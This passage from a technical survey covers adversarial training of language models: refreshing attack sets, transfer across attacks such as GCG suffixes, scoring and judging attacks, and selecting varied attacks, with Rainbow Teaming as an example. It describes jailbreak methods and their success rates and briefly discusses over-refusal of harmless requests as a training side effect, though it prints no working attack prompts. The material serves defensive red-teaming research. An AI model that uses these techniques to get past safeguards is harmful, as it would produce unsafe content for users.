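Suppose a builder makes $N$ new attacks every $T$ updates, using compute $c$ for each, and trains only on the latest set. Making attacks then takes $Nc/T$ compute per update, and the attacks used in training are on average about $T/2$ updates old. Doubling $T$ halves the compute per update but doubles the average age.

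The right interval between searches for new attacks depends on how quickly existing attacks stop working, which a short trial can measure. The builder makes a set of attacks, keeps some of them out of training, and re-runs those on the model after 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates. The share that still works will fall over time, and the next search should come before most of them have failed. Attacks used in training are unsuitable for this measurement because they would soon stop working even if the model had otherwise changed little.

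A fixed interval between searches is unlikely to suit the whole run. Zheng and colleagues' experience suggests searching more often at the start, when the model changes fastest, and less often later.

The builder also has to choose between improving old attacks and searching for new ones. Improving old attacks takes less compute, but it starts from weaknesses that earlier searches found, so it may keep returning to the same ones. R2D2 uses random resets to restore variety. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe and colleagues leave old attacks as they are and add 200 new ones in each round, made against the current model. They favor recent and high-loss attacks, so stale ones gradually drop out of use without being deleted. On several text classification tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below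 5%.

### More than one kind of attacker

Those low figures are for the attack the models trained on. Howe and colleagues also tested the models against different attacks. Training on GCG carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end of the prompt. When they moved the GCG string to a point 90% of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model of any size resisted it reliably, though they ran this test only once because it was expensive. If moving the same kind of string can defeat the training, refreshing the attacks more often won't help, because every new one would still be a suffix.

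Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several different kinds of attack. *MixAT* (2025) uses both small changes to the embeddings and prompts that an attacker model has rewritten to be more persuasive. Applying both attacks to the same prompt generally produced more robust models than training on them separately. The best proportion of persuasive prompts is unclear, because 50% and 90% both did better than the values around them and there was no overall trend.

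A single attacker can produce quite different attacks depending on its instructions. Feffer and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises, run by organisations such as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Each version named one of three areas of harm (physical, psychological or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same attacker model then wrote 100 prompts for each version and refined them with PAIR against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

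Instructions that included examples of attacks led to a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that explicitly defined harm did worse (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). Medium-length instructions (14.9%) did worse than short ones (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). The examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets could account for these results.

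The evidence about the harm itself is stronger because the researchers varied it deliberately. Naming a specific harm instead of a broad area lowered the success rate from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy, but raised it from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm. A typical change in the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31).

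The instructions therefore partly determine which failures a repository can contain. If nobody asks the attacker for psychological harm, the repository may contain no examples of it, and their absence is no evidence that the model is safe in that respect. Rewriting the instructions takes very little work compared with obtaining a stronger attacker, so a builder can run the same attacker with several versions. Storing each attack with the instructions that produced it also helps the builder see when a kind of failure is missing because nobody asked for it.

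## Scoring attacks and checking that they are real

Several attackers with varied instructions can produce more candidates than there is time to train on, so the builder needs to score each one. The ideal score would be how much training on that attack improves the model, but measuring this requires doing the training, so builders use quantities that are easier to compute. They also have to check that the attacks worked, because most scores rely on a label or a judge's verdict that may be wrong.

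### What each score measures

| Score | Formula | Favours | Overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | $p = k/n$ | Attacks that work reliably | Whether training can fix the failure |
| Loss | $-\log f_\theta(y \mid x)$ | Confident failures | Mistakes in the chosen answer $y$ |
| Margin | $z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$ | Inputs near the decision boundary | Confident failures, in some versions |
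| Gradient alignment | $\cos(g(x), \bar g)$ | Examples that push training in the common direction | Rare kinds of failure |
| Disagreement | $-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ | Attacks that work on some models but not others | Weaknesses that all the models share |
| Severity | Grade of the reply, for example 1 to 5 | Seriously harmful replies | How often the attack works |
| Novelty | $\min_{a \in R} d(x, a)$ | Attacks unlike any in the repository | Whether the attack is realistic |
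| Learnability | $p(1-p)$ | Attacks that work about half the time | Attacks that always work |

An attack $x$ succeeds $k$ times in $n$ attempts and works on a share $q$ of a group of models, such as saved versions of the target. The right answer is $y$, and $z_j$ is a classifier's raw score for class $j$. The gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the model's parameters is $g(x)$, and $\bar g$ is its average over the batch. $R$ is the repository, and $d$ is some measure of distance between two attacks.

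A margin near zero puts an input close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's two best classes tie, so a small change could flip the answer. Ye and colleagues choose images to attack with probability proportional to $1/(|m|+\epsilon)$, where $m$ is the margin and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This makes them about 20 times as likely to choose an image with a margin of 0.1 as one with a margin of 2. Because the formula ignores the sign, an image that the model gets confidently wrong, with a margin of −2, is as unlikely to be chosen as one with a margin of 2. Sood and colleagues keep the sign of the margin they use for prompt injections, so they can rank confident failures first.

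Ye and colleagues also try scoring examples by gradient alignment, with negative values set to zero. An example whose gradient points away from the batch average then cannot be selected, even if it exposes a weakness that no other example in the batch covers. Because both scores are unreliable early in training, Ye and colleagues choose images at random for the first two epochs.

Scoring severity requires a written scale. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses one where 1 is an outright refusal, 3 is partial compliance with heavy caveats, and 5 is full compliance. People graded the model's willingness to help, not the quality of its help, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would never run. Scoring novelty makes sense only for attacks that work, since a random string of characters is also unlike anything in the repository.

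### Why the hardest attack may not be the most useful

Ranking attacks by loss or success probability puts the hardest ones first, but some are hard only because the label is wrong. If a dataset lists a harmless question as harmful, the model's helpful answer counts as a failure with a high loss, and training on it teaches over-refusal (declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones). Other attacks can't be solved by any amount of training, such as an image changed so much that the object in it is completely hidden. Both kinds may keep their high scores however long the model trains, so they continue to take up places in the repository.

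An attack can also be genuine but so artificial that resisting it helps little in practice, as with the gibberish suffixes that R2D2 learned to refuse.

### A test of scores in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has a similar selection problem. A program can generate endless versions of a game or maze, called levels, and the trainer has to decide which ones the agent should practise on. Experiments on choosing levels are a cleaner test of selection scores than attack repositories, because the program can check whether the agent succeeded without a judge.

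Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, score a level by how badly the agent predicted its own reward there:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big|\hat V_t - V_t\big|$$

$V_t$ is the agent's prediction of the reward from step $t$ onwards, and $\hat V_t$ is a better estimate that the algorithm computes after the attempt. The score is high on levels that the agent sometimes solves, because its predictions there are often wrong, and low on impossible levels, where it soon learns to predict failure. The score should therefore pick out levels at the edge of the agent's ability without difficulty labels.

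The trainer ranks the levels by score and replays level $l$ with probability

$$P(l) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\mathrm{rank}(l)^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \mathrm{rank}(j)^{-1/\beta}} + \rho\,P_{\text{stale}}(l)$$

where $P_{\text{stale}}$ grows with the time since the agent last played the level, so that stale scores get updated. The best settings on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, were $\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.1$. With this $\beta$, the top-ranked level has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight of the next one, so it gets about 90% of replays until playing it changes its score.

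Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. Agents trained with selection earned 28% more reward on average than agents trained with random selection, and the gains were statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. Selection helped only when the formula used both scores and staleness. Other scores, such as the agent's uncertainty about its next action, helped in some games but had no effect or did harm in others.

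Later methods tried to select levels by regret, which is the reward the best possible agent would get on a level minus the reward the current agent gets. An impossible level has no regret, since even the best agent fails. Researchers rarely know what the best agent would achieve, so they estimate regret. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) replaces the best possible reward with the highest reward the agent has achieved on the level so far. Positive value loss (PVL) averages the prediction errors, counting only those where the outcome was better than the agent expected.

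Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that neither estimate is reliable. They ran a trained agent on 2,500 levels of JaxNav, a simulated robot-navigation task. The agent's success rates on these levels were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with the success rate. This is the wrong direction, because true regret on solvable levels falls as the success rate rises. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that many mastered levels scored about the same as useful ones.

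Agents already solved 84–97% of the stored levels that these estimates had selected. The average learnability of those levels was 0.01 to 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. Randomly generated levels also averaged 0.01, so by this measure the selected levels were barely better than random ones.

Rutherford and colleagues' method generates thousands of random levels, estimates the success rate $p$ on each, and stores those with the highest learnability, $p(1-p)$. They interpret $p$ as the chance of getting a success to learn from and $1-p$ as the room for improvement. The stored levels had an average learnability of 0.22. To test the trained agents, the researchers generated 10,000 solvable levels and compared each agent's success on the levels where it did worst. Training on learnable levels gave the best results on JaxNav and two maze tasks, though on JaxNav the agents had similar average success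 over all levels.

The methods differed in more than their scores, so Rutherford and colleagues also swapped the scores between them. Prioritized Level Replay improved when it used learnability instead of MaxMC, and their own method got worse when it used PVL, which suggests that the score caused at least part of the difference.

They also tested the failure rate, $1-p$, as a score of pure difficulty. It worked about as well as learnability when every available level was solvable. It did poorly when the pool included impossible levels, because it ranked those levels first.

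The exact shape of $p(1-p)$ matters less than its being zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$. On JaxNav, moving the peak to a success rate of 0.6 gave slightly better results, while a peak at 0.99 did badly. Giving the same score to every level the agent sometimes solved was worse than $p(1-p)$, but still beat all the regret-based methods on JaxNav and one of the maze tasks.

These results hold for tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness. For graded outcomes, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the rewards from repeated attempts at the same level. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that this variance equals $p(1-p)$ when every reward is 0 or 1. The choice of regret estimate also matters. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), agents did significantly better with MaxMC than with PVL, though better tuning might have helped PVL.

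### Using learnability for attacks

Whether learnability is a suitable score for an attack repository depends on how the builder trains the target. In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training favours those with above-average rewards. If every reply fails, or every reply succeeds, the model learns nothing from that prompt. But if the builder supplies the refusal, as in R2D2, an attack that always works still produces a strong training signal, even though its learnability is zero. Such attacks are also the most dangerous, so the builder shouldn't discard them just because they always work.

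Estimating $p$ takes many attempts. An attack that works 5% of the time has an 81% chance of failing four times in a row, which would give it an estimated learnability of zero. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) reduces the number of new attempts needed by reusing the results of earlier ones. Its sampler used a quarter of the samples of a full search to find batches of questions that were nearly as learnable.

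Even an exact success rate doesn't measure how well the model will respond to training. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained a small model briefly on 512 maths problems, about 3% of their collection, and measured how much its success rate changed on each problem in the collection. They then split the problems with low initial success rates into two halves, both averaging below 0.2%. Training on the half that had improved more in the trial gave a best accuracy of 43.4%, compared with 33.8% for the other half. A builder could similarly train briefly on a small random sample of attacks and see which others stop working. Attacks that still work would need to be fixed too, but perhaps by other means.

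Scores may be more useful for guiding the search for new attacks than for choosing among old ones. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) trained language models on puzzles from automatic generators. Their score for a puzzle is zero if the model never solves it, and otherwise the share of attempts that fail. Across six combinations of task and model, prioritising puzzles from a fixed pool by this score, rather than choosing them at random, changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +6.7 percentage points. On a dice-probability task, accuracy was 31.2% with the score and 31.9% with random choice. It rose to 62.5% when they made new kinds of puzzle by varying high-scoring ones, and to 71.8% when they also added random new kinds. Varying randomly chosen puzzles, with a simpler rule for when to vary them, gave 47.1%.

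### How an accurate judge can fill a repository with errors

The programs that generate mazes and puzzles can verify success, but attacks on language models usually need a judge. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 candidates truly succeed, and that a judge catches 90% of these but wrongly passes 3% of the rest:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 180 | 20 | 200 |
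| Failed attacks | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 97% of the candidates, yet 294 of the 474 attacks it accepts, or 62%, are false. In general,

$$\text{false share} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of candidates that truly succeed, $s$ is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly passes. As in the earlier two-round example, the false share grows as real successes become rarer: if only 1% of candidates succeed, it rises to 77% with the same judge.

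Keeping only the highest-scoring attacks can favor those the judge has overrated, because a score reflects both the harmfulness of the reply and the judge's error. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If the judge wrongly marks 3% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works has a 78% chance of being counted as a success at least once in 50 attempts. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, is especially prone to this. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after a correction for judge errors.

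Retraining further raises the share of false successes. Suppose the retrained model resists 80% of the 180 attacks that really worked but still gives the replies that the judge misreads. If the builder then keeps only the attacks that still appear to work, the repository will contain 36 real successes and 294 false ones, so 89% of its attacks will be false successes.

Real data can be just as bad. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people graded 6,642 replies that a first judge had accepted as harmful. They rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, which makes 78% of the accepted replies false. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but it also reports that level 1 was the most common grade and level 5 the rarest, which fits only the counts.)

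### Judges against human labels

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models. Only 5 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers also ran eight judges from this literature on the same replies. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 replies to GCG attacks on two older Llama models and counted 48 real successes. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

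| Judge | Real successes caught (of 48) | Failed attacks accepted | False share of accepted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 78% |
| GPT-4o, best of four prompts | 39 | 8 | 17% |

The judges wrongly passed between 0.6% and 4.5% of the failed attacks, so the 3% in the worked example is realistic. Attacks succeeded more often here, at 4.6% compared with 2% in the worked example. At a 2% success rate, about a third of the attacks accepted by the best judge would be false.

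The errors follow patterns that would skew which attacks a repository stores. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 successful attacks on the newer Llama model, 14 of which involved misinformation such as fake news. A builder who relied on it would store few attacks of that kind. OpenAI Moderation often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Training on those attacks would achieve little, because the model had already refused them.

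One GPT-4o prompt graded replies from 1 to 5. Counting grades of 3 and above as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, the same as the rate from human labels. Counting only grade 5 gave 1.3%, so the stricter threshold missed most of the real successes. The human labels all came from one person, and another person might judge some replies differently, especially jokes and fiction.

Liu and colleagues studied judge errors in their attacker-training loop, which targets guardrails (the filters around a model) in financial services. In each of 50 rounds, a judge grades from 0 to 1 how well the reply complied with the policy under attack, and a grade below 0.25 counts as a successful attack. The attacker's reward is 1 minus the grade, so partial progress earns some credit. The attacker learns by comparing attacks on the same goal, and the system skips any goal whose attacks all earned nearly the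 same reward.

In one task, the attacker must get a particular piece of personal information, such as a phone number, past a detector. It can disguise the number with unusual characters, but it could also evade the detector by leaving the number out. The training loop therefore credits an attack only if a checker finds the required value in it. A simple text match would reject some valid disguises, so Liu and colleagues compared more flexible checkers on 800 attacks. The best, a commercial model called Jev, passed 2.5% of the attacks that lacked the value and rejected 3% of those that contained it.

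The judge also sometimes counted an attack as a success when the reply broke a different rule from the one the attack targeted. Liu and colleagues found 274 attacks that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had counted as successes even though its explanations suggested this kind of error. One of the researchers reviewed them all and confirmed that none had achieved its goal. Jev rejected 223 of the 274 (81%). The researchers had picked out suspicious cases, so these figures don't show how common such errors are. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether removing the errors improves training.

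### A checking procedure

A builder can start with tests that need no judgement about harm. These tests discard technical failures and confirm that each attack still contains what the task requires and still makes the original harmful request after any rewriting. The builder should also test the judge on replies whose correct score is known, such as a refusal that names a weapon or an obvious parody of fake news. If the judge counts these as successful attacks, the builder should improve its prompt or replace it before scoring real candidates.

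A second judge then reviews only the accepted attacks, which keeps the added compute low. It should be given the goal and the criterion for success, and it should not have been trained on the first judge's verdicts. Liu and colleagues trained a small model called Laya on Opus's labels, which raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%, but a model trained this way can also reproduce Opus's mistakes.

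Jev's results give a rough idea of what a second judge might achieve. It rejected 81% of the known false successes, but it accepted only 66.5% of the ordinary replies that Opus had counted as successes. If both rates applied to the worked example, about 120 real and 55 false successes would remain. The false share would fall from 62% to 31%, but 60 real attacks would also be rejected.

Judges often make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they're right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge assessed 54% of replies correctly overall, but only 17% of those that the other three judges all got wrong.

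People should therefore check a sample of the accepted attacks. The sample has to be random, since the highest-scoring attacks may contain more errors than the rest. If 62 of 100 attacks drawn from the 474 are false, the false share of the whole set is probably between 53% and 71%. Cases where the judges disagree are also worth reading, but checking a random sample of the rejected attacks would find little, because only about 1 in 476 is a real success.

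The audit also corrects the reported success rate. In the worked example, the judge's success rate is 4.74%, and multiplying this by the 38% of accepted attacks that are real gives 1.8%. This is below the true rate of 2% because the judge missed 20 successes.

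## Choosing which attacks to keep

After the checks, a builder has a list of confirmed attacks, each with a score, and often more than the repository can hold. Keeping only the highest-scoring attacks can waste space, because each attack is scored on its own. The top ten may be ten wordings of one trick, and nine of them would take up places that could have gone to attacks exposing other failures.

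### Rules for choosing a set

A threshold rule keeps every attack whose score reaches a fixed value. Yun and colleagues apply one to their estimate of harm. A builder can apply the rule to each attack as it arrives but can't control how many pass, and if one wording of a trick passes, the others usually do too. Top-k selection ranks the candidates and keeps the best $k$. This fixes the size of the set, but the set can still contain several wordings of the same trick.

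Another option is to sample in proportion to score, drawing attack $i$ with probability $s_i / \sum_j s_j$, where $s_i$ is its score. Weaker attacks then have some chance of being kept. However, a trick's chance of being drawn is proportional to the summed scores of all its wordings, so a trick the attacker repeated fifty times will crowd out one it found once.

A builder can also sort the candidates into categories and keep only the best attack in each. This prevents any one category from filling the set, but someone has to define the categories first.

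The last rule is greedy selection, which builds the set one attack at a time and counts both score and coverage. The value of a set $S$ is

$$F(S) = \sum_{a \in S} s(a) + \lambda\,|T(S)|$$

where $T(S)$ is the collection of failure types that $S$ represents, $|T(S)|$ is how many there are, and $\lambda$ is the value of one more type. At each step the rule adds the attack that raises $F$ most. An attack of a new type gains its score plus $\lambda$, while an attack of a type already in the set gains only its score.

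This formula has diminishing returns. If a set $A$ is part of a larger set $B$, an attack $a$ outside both adds at least as much to $A$ as to $B$:

$$F(A \cup \{a\}) - F(A)\ \ge\ F(B \cup \{a\}) - F(B)$$

An attack may add less to $B$ because $B$ may already contain one of the same type. Mathematicians call functions with such diminishing returns submodular. *PRISM* (2026), which uses greedy selection to pick a varied set of samples from a language model, cites a 1978 result by Nemhauser and colleagues for these functions. If adding an item never lowers the value of a set, greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible set of that size. This guarantee doesn't show whether $F$ rewards the right things.

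Under the formula, a second attack of the same type adds nothing, though a few examples of each type may be useful. *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025) uses a softer version that caps the total value of each category's items at $\tau$. A category contributes $\min(\tau, \sum_i q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the value of item $i$.

Without categories, a builder can measure how different the attacks are. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, do this for a model's replies to a single prompt. To choose $n$ replies, they repeatedly add the reply $a$ with the highest value of

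$$q(a) + \frac{\lambda}{n-1} \sum_{b \in S} d(a,b)$$

where $q(a)$ is the quality of the reply, $S$ is the set chosen so far, and $d$ is the distance between two replies in the model's internal representation. The guarantee is weaker here, at half the best possible value. Adding up distances also favours oddities, since an item unlike everything else is far from every item in the set. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) avoids this with a facility-location rule, which gives credit for each candidate in the pool that has a close relative in the chosen set. An oddity has few relatives and earns little.

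### Four places for eight attacks

In this invented example, eight attacks have passed the checks and the repository has room for four. An attack's score is the share of its attempts that succeed.

| Attack | Score | Failure type |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Role play |
| B | 0.93 | Role play |
| C | 0.91 | Role play |
| D | 0.88 | Role play |
| E | 0.80 | Translation |
| F | 0.70 | Instructions hidden in a document |
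| G | 0.55 | Translation |
| H | 0.40 | Request in the past tense |

The rules choose quite different sets:

| Rule | Attacks kept | Failure types | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | A, B, C, D | 1 | 3.67 |
| Random | Any four | 2.8 on average | 3.06 on average |
| Greedy, $\lambda = 0.5$ | A, E, F, B | 3 | 3.38 |
| Greedy, $\lambda = 0.6$ | A, E, F, H | 4 | 2.85 |
| Best in each category | A, E, F, H | 4 | 2.85 |

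Top-k has the highest total score and the worst coverage. It keeps A, B, C and D, which all represent the same failure type. Of the 70 ways to draw four attacks from the eight, this is the only one that covers a single type.

Greedy selection with $\lambda = 0.5$ starts with A. B is another role-play attack, so it now gains only its own score of 0.93, while E is worth $0.80 + 0.5 = 1.30$ and F is worth 1.20. The rule takes E and then F. For the last place, B's 0.93 narrowly beats H's 0.90. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.6 lifts H to 1.00, which is enough to take the place from B. At that setting, the builder will give up as much as 0.6 of score for a new failure type. The builder still has to judge whether an attack that works 40% of the time is worth more than a second role-play attack that works 93% of the time.

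Sampling in proportion to score does worse here than choosing at random. The first draw has a 60% chance of being a role-play attack, compared with 50% if every attack is equally likely, and H's chance of being drawn first drops from 12.5% to 6.5%. A score threshold of 0.75 would keep A to E, which is one more attack than there is space for and covers only two types.

Top-k fails in this example because the four highest-scoring attacks all use the same trick. If each had used a different trick, top-k would have done as well as any other rule. But attackers tend to settle on a few tricks that work, as Tava's did, so the highest-scoring attacks are likely to share tricks.

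Which attacks to keep also depends on what the set is for. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) generates a large pool of attack prompts and picks a subset to serve as a safety benchmark. The selection rule with the highest effectiveness reached 81.8%. Another reached only 73.3% but produced the benchmark that best distinguished between models. A benchmark can't rank models if almost every attack works on almost all of them.

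### Does coverage improve training?

The best direct comparison of difficulty and coverage comes from fine-tuning without attacks. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) used five difficulty scores to select subsets of 1% to 75% of the training data for two language models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random subsets often worked as well as the hardest examples, and sometimes better.

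To find out why, they grouped the training examples by similarity and measured how much each subset's distribution across the groups differed from the full data's. Random subsets always matched the full data best. Accuracy was lower when the match was worse, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. But these correlations combine subsets of different sizes. A larger subset resembles the full data more closely and also trains a better model, so the correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage alone.

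Pandia and colleagues then selected for coverage directly. They divided the data into as many groups as they wanted examples and drew one example at random from each. On the multiple-choice questions, this was about as good as a random subset, but it did better on Tülu 3, a mixture of training data from many domains. With 5% of that data, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 62.6%, compared with 61.2% for a random subset and 59.6% for the best of the difficulty scores in the earlier experiments. Training on all the data gave 62.2%. On writing code, random selection did better with 5% of the data (36.5% against 31.8%), but coverage did better with 25% (40.2% against 37.5%).

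Choosing the hardest example from each group instead of a random one did not improve results, and it made them worse when the subsets were small. This method is similar to keeping the best attack in each category, so the categories may matter more than the ranking within them. An important difference is that the builder of an attack repository wants to fix failures and has already discarded most of the examples the model handles well.

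Choosing hard examples can still help in safety training. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into the data for fine-tuning three models on other tasks. Hard safety examples consistently led to lower attack success rates than easy ones, while randomly mixed safety data gave very inconsistent results. These results are compatible with the finding on coverage, because a varied set could still work better than a hard one.

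Hajra and colleagues come closer to a test of variety in safety training. They collected unsafe replies in three ways, generating 64 replies per prompt for each, and trained a model to prefer refusals over the unsafe replies. Before training, 75% of test prompts drew at least one unsafe reply in 64 attempts. This fell to 36% after training on replies from ordinary sampling, 41% with an older method of varying replies, and 24% with their own diverse selection. However, their method usually found more unsafe replies, and more varied ones, than ordinary sampling, so either the number or the variety could explain the result.

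### Score and diversity in image training

Researchers working on images had already combined the two aims. Fan, Liu and Chen (2022), in *Case-Aware Adversarial Training*, choose which training images to attack at each update. They estimate what the network would gain from image $x$ with correct label $y$ as

$$w = \max_{k \neq y} \log p_k - \log p_y$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ when it sees the attacked version of $x$. Fan and colleagues justify this as a measure of uncertainty, but it is the margin with its sign reversed, so the rule actually favours confident failures over borderline cases.

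Computing $w$ exactly would mean attacking every image first, which the selection is meant to avoid. Fan and colleagues found that attacks on the same image at neighbouring updates produce similar predictions, so they discard the attacks but store a weight for each image and reuse it. After each attack, the image's weight becomes the average of its previous weight and the new $w$. Images that the rule doesn't choose keep their old weights.

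To keep each batch diverse, the method allows no image to appear twice and gives every class the same number of places. On CIFAR-10, it reached 60% accuracy under attack in 2.37 hours, while plain adversarial training needed 7.50 hours. The speedup was smaller at lower targets (0.67 hours against 0.85 to reach 50%) and on MNIST (942 seconds against 1,075 to reach 90%). Fan and colleagues didn't test the weights and the class balancing separately, so it's unclear which of them produced the speedup.

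They also varied the number of images per update. Training on CIFAR-10 got faster as this number rose to about 256, then slower as it rose further. When batches were small, most of the stored weights were out of date, and when they were large, they already contained the most informative images, so weighted selection became more like random selection. Similarly, a rule for selecting attacks should make little difference if the repository has room for nearly all of them.

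### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method for keeping the best attack in each category. The method stores prompts in a grid, with ten kinds of harm (such as fraud, self-harm and cybercrime) along one side and ten attack styles (such as role play, slang and misspellings) along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The design comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search method that looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best one.

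A language model writes the first prompts, and the search then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a stored prompt at random to serve as the parent.
2. Choose a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
3. Have a language model rewrite the parent twice, first to fit the cell's kind of harm and then to fit its attack style.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
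5. Give the new prompt to the target model.
6. Have a judge model compare the reply with the reply to the prompt that now occupies the cell.
7. If the new reply is more harmful, or the cell is empty, store the new prompt there and delete any old one.

For the second step, each cell $z$ has a fitness $F(z)$, the probability that the safety classifier Llama Guard gives to the reply being unsafe. The search chooses a cell with probability proportional to $e^{-F(z)/0.1}$. (The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign, but according to its text, the search favours low fitness.) A cell with a fitness of 0.5 is about 90 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.95, so the search rarely chooses cells that already have a strong attack.

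Step 6 uses a comparison instead of a numerical score. The judge sees only the two replies and votes several times, with their order swapped, because language models can favour whichever reply comes first. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried replacing a prompt whenever Llama Guard's probability was higher for the new one. That version did better when evaluated with Llama Guard but worse with GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting the classifier's mistakes. It also almost stopped updating the grid once scores neared the maximum of 1. A comparison has no maximum, so the search could keep improving attacks that already worked.

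After 2,000 iterations against Llama 2-chat 7B, GPT-4 judged that 92% of the stored prompts drew an unsafe reply. The figure was about the same for Llama 3-Instruct 8B and 98% for two less cautious models. In this method, keeping an attack also affects what the search finds next, because every new prompt starts from a stored one. Success rates were lower when the researchers wrote each prompt from scratch or improved each cell using only its own prompt, so a trick that works for one category, such as fraud, can evidently be adapted to another, such as hacking.

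Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, for a total of 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the grids and kept the other 300 for testing.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Held-out prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR attacks | 14% | 0% |
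| New Rainbow Teaming search against the current model | 92% | 39% |
| MMLU accuracy (general knowledge) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K accuracy (school mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |

The fall to 0.3% overstates the repair because the held-out prompts came from the same search, used the same categories and targeted the old model. When the researchers ran the whole search again on the trained model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked. That is still a large improvement on 92%, and they expected further rounds of attack and training to lower it more. The fall in PAIR's success rate is encouraging because PAIR is a different attack, though its success rate was only 14% to begin with.

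A model's helpfulness rating also fell slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513. The training data contained only attacks, and none of the tests directly counted refusals of harmless requests, so some over-refusal could have gone unnoticed. Samvelyan and colleagues didn't train a model on 1,200 attacks chosen in some other way, so their experiment shows that a varied set of attacks is good training data, but not how much the selection rule contributed.

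### Removing near-duplicates

A grid doesn't prevent repeats by itself, because one prompt can fit several categories. Without the filter in step 4, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts' average overlap in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had found a few very effective prompts and copied them into many cells with small changes. The filter discarded about 24% of new prompts. It compares each prompt only with its parent, so near-copies with different parents can still get through.

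A more thorough approach is to compare each candidate with everything in the repository. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, offers three methods. The first removes exact copies by comparing short codes computed from each text. The second removes near-copies using MinHash. The third finds texts with similar meanings by comparing embeddings, and keeps an index on disk so that it can check new data against earlier runs. The stored index suits a repository that grows over many rounds.

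MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of short character sequences in the two texts. Identical sets give 1, and sets with nothing in common give 0. *FUSE* (2026) computed this measure for 200 harmful test questions and found 38 to be redundant at a threshold of 0.80, leaving 162 effectively distinct questions. All the repeats came from one source, which had contributed 66 questions. Counting repeats as separate evidence makes a measured success rate look more precise than it is. In this case, a confidence interval should be about 11% wider.

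Some duplicates come from the requests used to write the attacks. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that more than 11% of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, consists of almost exact copies, so a builder who starts an attack from each request will repeat them. Builders also repeat aims deliberately. *PHANTOM* (2026) contains nearly 30,000 attacks but only 7,826 different harmful aims. It measures redundancy by grouping similar prompts, counting all but one in each group as redundant, and dividing that count by the total number of prompts. If we group the eight invented attacks by failure type, four of them are redundant, or 50%.

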